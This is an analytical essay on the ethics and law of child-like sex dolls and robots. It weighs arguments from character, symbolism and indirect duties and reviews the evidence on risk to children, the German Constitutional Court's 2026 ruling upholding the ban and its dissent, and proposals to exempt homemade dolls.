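The first answer uses the wrong figure. It should use the share of doll users who are paedophiles, which may be far higher than 5%. The second answer is too simple, because we don't usually judge people's characters by results they could not have foreseen. A man with good reason to think a doll will help him stay away from children does not become callous because a later study finds otherwise, though he would be at fault if he ignored evidence he had.

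Danaher's third answer is better, but his example of a beating is unfair because a beating has a victim. He also mentions imitation meat, which some philosophers think is wrong to eat even if eating real meat is worse. That is a closer parallel, and it may help Moen and Sterri, because many people would think well of someone who eats imitation meat out of concern for animals. A simpler reply to Moen and Sterri is that the man deserves credit for keeping away from children, but so does someone with the same attraction who does so without a doll. Using the doll earns him extra credit only if he has good reason to think it helps.

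### Does kindness to a robot count?

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, argues that cruelty to a robot counts against a person but kindness to one does not count in their favour. He sees cruelty in a man who beats a lifelike robot dog while it cowers and cries out, but nothing to admire in a man who pats his robot dog every day and takes it for walks.

Sparrow gives two explanations for why cruelty to a robot can show vice even though kindness to one doesn't show virtue. First, failure counts against virtue more than it excuses vice. We think a bungled attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes us doubt that the person really meant to help. Second, Aristotle held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit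 from kindness, but a person can be cruel without that understanding. Sparrow makes an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a living creature, and he allows that wincing when somebody kicks a robot dog may show real concern for dogs.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice requires knowledge too, because a person can't deliberately do wrong without knowing what he is doing. He also suggests that people might practise kindness on robots to become kinder to one another. Sparrow can accept this suggestion, since he denies only that the practice is itself kindness.

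*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people share Sparrow's intuition. In the study, 146 American adults each read four short stories about someone's treatment of a robot, all from one of ten levels of behaviour ranging from very bad to very good. Wang and colleagues report that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty. Their main evidence is that a cubic curve fitted the ratings best, but this proves little because every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, which need not be the neutral one. The average ratings are more persuasive. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the person's virtue at about 3.1 for the worst behaviour and 7.9 for the best, almost equally far from the midpoint. Sparrow's intuition may therefore be less common than he supposed, although he was also arguing about how people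 ought to judge, which a survey cannot settle.

Sparrow does not discuss what his view implies for the dolls. It implies that an owner deserves no praise for being tender towards a child-like doll, because the doll cannot benefit. But the man in Moen and Sterri's example is concerned for real children, who can benefit, so Sparrow's reason for withholding praise does not apply to him. The man still needs practical wisdom about whether the doll will help, and Sparrow leaves open whether we should judge that wisdom by the facts or by what the person could have known. Danaher's second answer assumes that we should judge it by the facts.

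### Three test cases

Mulert imagines someone who uses a robot that simulates refusal and who lives and dies alone on an island. If the robot were child-like, no child would ever be at risk or hear about it. Mulert thinks many people would still find the act wrong, and she concludes that it is wrong in itself. On Tillson's view the user still disrespects children, and on Sparrow's the act still means what people elsewhere would take it to mean. But if a symbol's importance depends on its consequences, as Danaher argued in 2017, there is little to object to in this case.

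The claim about character is stronger in the island example, because the man's desires are the same wherever he lives. Coeckelbergh doubts that it makes sense to call a totally isolated person virtuous, both because virtue that never affects anything seems morally irrelevant and because we could not know that the person had it. The second reason does not apply to the man on the island, since we are told what he enjoys. Our reaction to him may still be unreliable, because it is hard to picture such a man without also picturing him near children, and some of our unease may be fear of what he would do to them.

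The two claims lead to different verdicts on a person who uses a doll to keep himself from offending against children. On Sparrow's account of meaning, a private purpose cannot change what the act represents, so his act is as disrespectful as anyone else's. But his character may be better than that of a user who has never thought about children's welfare. Mulert would say that he is alone and so has nobody to respect. Yet she also thinks that pupils who act out bullying in an anti-bullying workshop may do nothing wrong, because the workshop affirms kindness. If the workshop's purpose can help to redeem that simulation, she needs to explain why the purpose of protecting children cannot help to redeem this one. A clinic that supplied a doll as part of treatment would be an even harder case for her, since a therapist would also be involved.

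The third case is a real one from 2013, when the children's charity Terre des Hommes put "Sweetie", a computer-generated ten-year-old girl, into online chat rooms. Men offered her money for sexual acts in front of a webcam, and the charity gave the police details of those it could identify. Like a doll, Sweetie could not be wronged. But the men believed she was a real child and were trying to abuse her, not simulate abuse, so they showed as much about their characters as if she had existed. Danaher admits that his own example, a user who mistakes a robot for a child, is probably contrived. The mistake was easy to make online because a screen hides what anyone in the same room as a doll would notice.

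The charity's actions are a problem for any simple version of the symbolic claim. Its staff made a lifelike image of a child and let men believe that she was available for sex, yet hardly anyone who knew why would say that they had insulted children. A well-informed observer would consider what the makers were using the image for, as well as its likeness to a child, when judging what it expresses. The guilt of the men who approached Sweetie also does not carry over to the owner of a doll, because the owner knows that no child is there.

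## Indirect duties and the risk to real children

Immanuel Kant thought that people have no duties to animals, yet he condemned cruelty to them. In his lectures on ethics, which survive in students' notes, he says that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. Kant adds that anyone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too, and he mentions Hogarth's engravings of a boy who starts by tormenting a dog and ends as a murderer. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that cruelty dulls our sympathy with an animal's pain, and so weakens a natural feeling that helps us to treat each other well.

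Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction, extended the argument to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a paper she first presented in 2012. Social robots are built to interact with people and encourage attachment. Darling points out that parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because it is expensive and partly because a child who kicks something so lifelike may go on to kick a living thing. She suggests that the law might protect such robots for the same kind of reason it protects animals.

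Kant accepted that animals feel pain, so in his argument a man who is cruel to them gets used to real suffering. Robots do not suffer, so Darling's argument depends on people's tendency to respond to robots as if they did. People have less to respond to in a silent doll. The fear about the dolls is that an owner will get used to acting on a sexual desire for children, which he may do while treating the doll tenderly and without hardening himself to anyone's pain.

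Either way, the argument rests on a claim about cause and effect. Kant expects cruelty to damage character, though he may seem to be objecting to bad character itself, as a virtue ethicist would, because he classes the duty as one to oneself. Danaher based his 2014 argument on purely robotic acts to avoid any such prediction, but he then needed the moralistic premise, which followers of Mill reject. They can accept an indirect duty because it protects people, but only if the facts support the causal claim. If dolls turned out to make their users less dangerous, the same reasoning would favour allowing them.

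### Cause, substitute or warning sign

Defenders of the bans usually claim that using a doll lowers a person's inhibitions or strengthens their desire for a real child. Arkin hypothesizes that a robot could substitute for a child, as methadone does for heroin. British prosecutors also relied on a more cautious claim, which doesn't require dolls to cause abuse. After police found large numbers of indecent images in one importer's home, the Crown Prosecution Service said that dolls "can be an indicator of other offending" (quoted in Danaher).

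There is some evidence for this. Of the first seven people British authorities charged with importing dolls, six also faced allegations connected with child pornography, according to *Child sex dolls and robots*. *Sexpuppen mit kindlichem Erscheinungsbild* (2026), the order in which the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban, gives a later figure from Britain's National Crime Agency. In 75% of the cases where the discovery of a doll led to a search, officers also found digital child pornography in the suspect's home. Both figures may overstate the rate among doll owners in general. Border officers had intercepted far more dolls than the seven charges account for, and police may have been more willing to search or charge people they already suspected of something else. Still, 75% is so high that a doll is probably a good sign of an interest in such images.

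An anonymous reviewer of Danaher's 2019 article, *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, objected that a correlation cannot justify a ban. In the reviewer's example, every burglar has a tattoo, half the population has one, and 5% of tattooed people commit burglaries, but it would be absurd to make tattoos a crime. Danaher, who does not endorse the indicator argument, replies that this is absurd only because we have good reason to think tattoos do not cause burglary and the two have nothing else in common. With dolls, there is some suspicion of a causal link, and owning one and offending against children both involve a sexual interest in children.

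This reply fails. The suspicion of a causal link is the claim that dolls encourage offending, which needs separate evidence. The shared sexual interest explains why the same people would own dolls and collect images even if neither led to the other. A doll may well be a good reason to search someone's home, but if the police find nothing, the indicator argument gives no reason to punish the owner for the doll. The argument also fits badly with the sentences in *R v Dobson*, where the court gave the defendant two years for importing a doll and eight months for making and possessing indecent images of children. If the doll mattered mainly as a sign of offences like those, one would expect it to have received the shorter sentence.

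### Could a trial test Arkin's hypothesis?

In the 2019 article, Danaher describes several approaches a regulator might take. The state could encourage the robots with tax breaks, leave them to ordinary safety law, or allow a limited, licensed release while it learns more. It could also discourage them, as many countries discourage smoking, or ban them. Danaher had earlier favoured experimenting with technologies whose effects are uncertain, so he is partly questioning his own position when he asks whether child-like robots are an exception.

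As in 2014, Danaher accepts that proof of a benefit to children would outweigh the objections from character. Even then, he would allow only licensed facilities and selected therapists to use the robots, as part of a wider treatment. But nobody has proved any such benefit, so a government must decide whether to permit a trial. Danaher thinks a trial is worth running only if there is a plausible way the robots could help and a reasonable prospect of finding out whether they do. As an example that fails both conditions, he describes an inventor who wants money for a perpetual motion machine, won't show anyone the designs, and insists on running the test himself.

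One of Danaher's two doubts about the mechanism is that Arkin's proposal goes against current practice. Therapists generally regard paedophilia as incurable and teach patients not to act on their desires, using cognitive behavioural therapy and sometimes drugs that suppress the sex drive. The German Dunkelfeld project, which has treated people this way since 2005, reports good results, though its control groups were not randomised. A reviewer wondered whether therapists discourage the use of child pornography because making it harms real children. Danaher found no clear sign of this but thought it plausible. If so, current practice is weaker evidence about dolls, which can be made without harming anyone.

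He also doubts Arkin's apparent assumption that people can get rid of a desire by venting it, since experiments on anger suggest the opposite. In one, people who hit a punching bag while picturing someone they were angry with were more likely to punish that person afterwards. But anger is an imperfect model for sexual desire, which usually subsides for a time once satisfied. Methadone reduces the craving for heroin by acting on the same receptors, not by venting. A substitute could therefore work even if venting does not, but Arkin's analogy leaves unclear what about a doll would have a similar effect.

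Moen and Sterri, who defended the character of some doll users, also think the evidence supports Arkin. They cite a survey in which paedophiles said that pornography reduced their urges, a study that found no clear causal link between pornography and sex crime, and research on reoffending in which viewing child pornography was not by itself a risk factor for physical abuse. They also cite national statistics showing that offences against children did not rise as such material became easier to get. Danaher answers that this evidence is indirect and that they leave out contrary findings. About 30% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had also physically abused children, and the true figure may be higher because much abuse goes unreported. Most kinds of crime also fell in many countries over the same period, so the national statistics may have another explanation.

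Danaher is right that the evidence is mixed, but his 30% figure has the same weakness as the British figures. It shows that some people do both things, not that one leads to the other. Almost all the research on either side concerns images, many of real children, and a doll may affect its user differently.

Danaher gives more weight to his doubts that a trial would produce a trustworthy answer. In the trial he has in mind, therapists would give the robots to some patients and compare them with a control group. He says well-documented problems in scientific institutions make such a trial unlikely to give clear guidance. The effect on abuse would also be hard to measure. Child abuse is a hidden crime, so researchers would need many patients and many years, or would have to settle for what patients told them about their urges. If the robots did raise the risk of abuse, the children harmed would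 not have consented to the trial.

These are good reasons for a government to spend its money elsewhere, but weaker reasons to forbid a trial that someone else wants to fund. Danaher, however, says the source of the money does not much matter. The same reasons also count against any claim that the robots are dangerous, because a study that could not detect a benefit would be unlikely to detect a harm.

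### Surveys of doll owners

When the German parliament debated its ban in 2020, its research service found no studies of how the dolls affect their users. The first studies appeared after the law had passed, and the Federal Constitutional Court summarises their results. Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley's 2022 survey-based study, *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, found no evidence that owners posed a higher risk to children, and no specific evidence that the dolls protected children. In a 2026 study, Harper and Lievesley concluded that fictional sexual materials, including dolls, might make people attracted to children less likely to offend, because such materials provide satisfaction.

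In a 2024 study, Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss analysed statements from people affected by the German ban about its effects on them. They found nothing to suggest that using the dolls increased risk, but said their data could not show that the dolls protected children.

Self-reports are useful for learning why people own dolls and what they believe the dolls do for them, but they are much less reliable on whether owners abuse children. Few people will admit to a serious crime even in an anonymous survey, and anyone already in prison for one is unlikely to receive the questionnaire. People who have lost their dolls to a new law also have the same motive as Takagi's customers to describe the dolls as harmless. Comparing owners with non-owners would not fully solve the problem, because people who buy dolls may already have been unusually likely or unlikely to abuse children. Researchers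 would have to follow people from before they acquired a doll to separate its effect from the kind of person who buys one. Even a study that found no sign of extra risk would not establish that there is none, especially when the offence is rare and hidden.

Clinicians have seen very few cases. Klaus Beier, a sexologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin and spokesman for the prevention network Kein Täter werden ("Don't become an offender"), told a television programme in 2020 that his few patients gave no sign that dolls made them more likely to offend. He still worried that dolls could distort how a user perceives children, which is a known risk factor. The network's coordinator in Ulm said that none of the seven patients asked believed a doll would help him avoid offending. The two men who later challenged the German law said that a doll would help them do so.

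### The German ruling

Section 184l of the German Criminal Code, which came into force on 1 July 2021, punishes making or selling a child-like sex doll with up to five years in prison, and buying or possessing one with up to three. The police recorded 52 cases in 2025. The two complainants described themselves as paedophiles who had given up their dolls because of the law, and one said he had also been building a doll. The Court rejected their complaints by six votes to two in an order dated 21 May 2026 and published on 3 July.

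The men relied mainly on their right to sexual self-determination. Under German law, no public interest can justify state intrusion into the core of private life, and they argued that what a person does alone at home belongs to that core. The Court agreed that the ban seriously intrudes on privacy and punishes people long before any attack on a child. But it held that using a doll falls outside the core because it may endanger children. The judges could therefore weigh the men's freedom against children's physical, psychological and sexual integrity, which the state is "not only authorised but obliged to protect", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's English press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints challenging criminal law provisions* (2026).

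The Court can review a legislature's prediction closely, or intervene only when the prediction is plainly wrong. Here it chose a standard between the two and asked whether parliament's prediction was tenable, given what parliament could have known. The Court acknowledged that no clear scientific findings existed in 2021 or exist now. But it said parliament did not have to wait for more evidence, because the subject is so difficult to research.

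The Bundesverfassungsgericht drew on what six experts had told a Bundestag committee about the proposed offence in December 2020, and did not commission an expert opinion of its own. Four of the six opposed the offence and a fifth was rather critical, largely because there was no proof that the dolls endanger children. The sixth, the prosecutor Julia Bussweiler, supported it. She reported that dolls were turning up more often in abuse investigations, and that in one large case, in Bergisch Gladbach, offenders had used them to practise acts they later committed against children. The Court relied on her account, on television remarks by Beier and the Ulm coordinator, and on the British figure of 75%. It accepted that the dolls might lower inhibitions in some users but not in others, so it saw no conflict between the ban and the complainants' own experience.

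If users do differ in this way, a ban could protect some children while putting others at risk, a possibility the complainants had raised. The Court did not estimate which group is larger. It held that parliament may act on one tenable view of the risk, without itself finding that the dolls are dangerous. Christian Rath, a commentator for the newspaper taz, complained in *Verbot von Kindersexpuppen* (2026) that the Court had upheld the ban although the facts were anything but clear.

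The Court also accepted a second aim, to stop people from gradually coming to see sexual acts with children as normal. It drew on an older ruling on violent films, which held that even a fictional portrayal can offend against human dignity if it presents people as objects to be used at will. This reasoning is close to the symbolic claim that a doll expresses disrespect for children, but the judges also tied it to a prediction that such objects can weaken people's respect for children and so raise the danger of abuse.

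Justice Offenloch, who wrote the only published dissent, called the offence "legislation of morality which lacks a sufficient rational basis". He accepted the standard of tenability but thought it required some positive evidence, and not merely a fear that nobody had disproved. He found the majority's evidence far too thin:

- People attracted to children are likely to be over-represented both among doll owners and among abusers, so the overlap that Bussweiler described is no sign that one causes the other.
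- Beier had said that he saw no increased danger in his own patients.
- The seven patients in Ulm had said whether a doll would help them, not whether it would make them more dangerous.

Offenloch also denied that the risk could take private use out of the protected core of private life. He argued that someone who uses a doll would still have to decide to attack a child, and is normally free not to. In this respect, he said, the doll is no different from wicked thoughts, which also tend to precede abuse. This is his weakest argument as it stands, because the law often restricts things, such as guns, that do harm only if someone later misuses them. But German law does not treat owning a gun as part of that core, and Offenloch's point is that the core would protect very little if a possible later crime were enough to remove something from it.

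He found the fear of normalisation far-fetched, since sex with children is already an absolute taboo and carries heavy penalties. He left open whether the state could restrict the dolls to spare people unwanted encounters with them, perhaps by banning advertising, public display and sales to minors.

### Dolls made at home

Chatterjee's *Child sex dolls and robots* also starts from harm but proposes a narrower law. She separates dolls modelled on a real child, for instance from photographs or a body scan, from those that are pure fantasy. She would criminalise creating, distributing or possessing a doll based on a real child. She thinks a ban on fantasy dolls is harder to justify because no child is involved in making them. The best argument she finds for one is that circulating the dolls helps make abuse seem normal. That may justify punishing people who distribute fantasy dolls, or who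 make or keep them for distribution. It does not justify punishing someone who makes a doll and keeps it at home, which she thinks would be an unjustifiable intrusion on privacy and freedom of expression. She would still want grooming offences to cover anyone who showed a doll to a child.

German law has no such exemption. Legal commentators disagree about whether the ban on making dolls covers someone who makes one only for personal use, and the Federal Constitutional Court did not settle the question. The disagreement matters little in practice, because anyone who finishes a doll then possesses it, and possession is a crime.

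Whether Chatterjee's exemption makes sense depends on how the dolls are supposed to endanger children. If the danger is that the public will come to see abuse as normal, a doll that nobody else knows about doesn't add to it. Offenloch similarly says that the majority's worry about normalisation concerns dealings in public, not private use. But if using a doll lowers the user's own inhibitions, a homemade one is as dangerous as one from a shop, and the exemption would leave children exposed to the people the German parliament was worried about.
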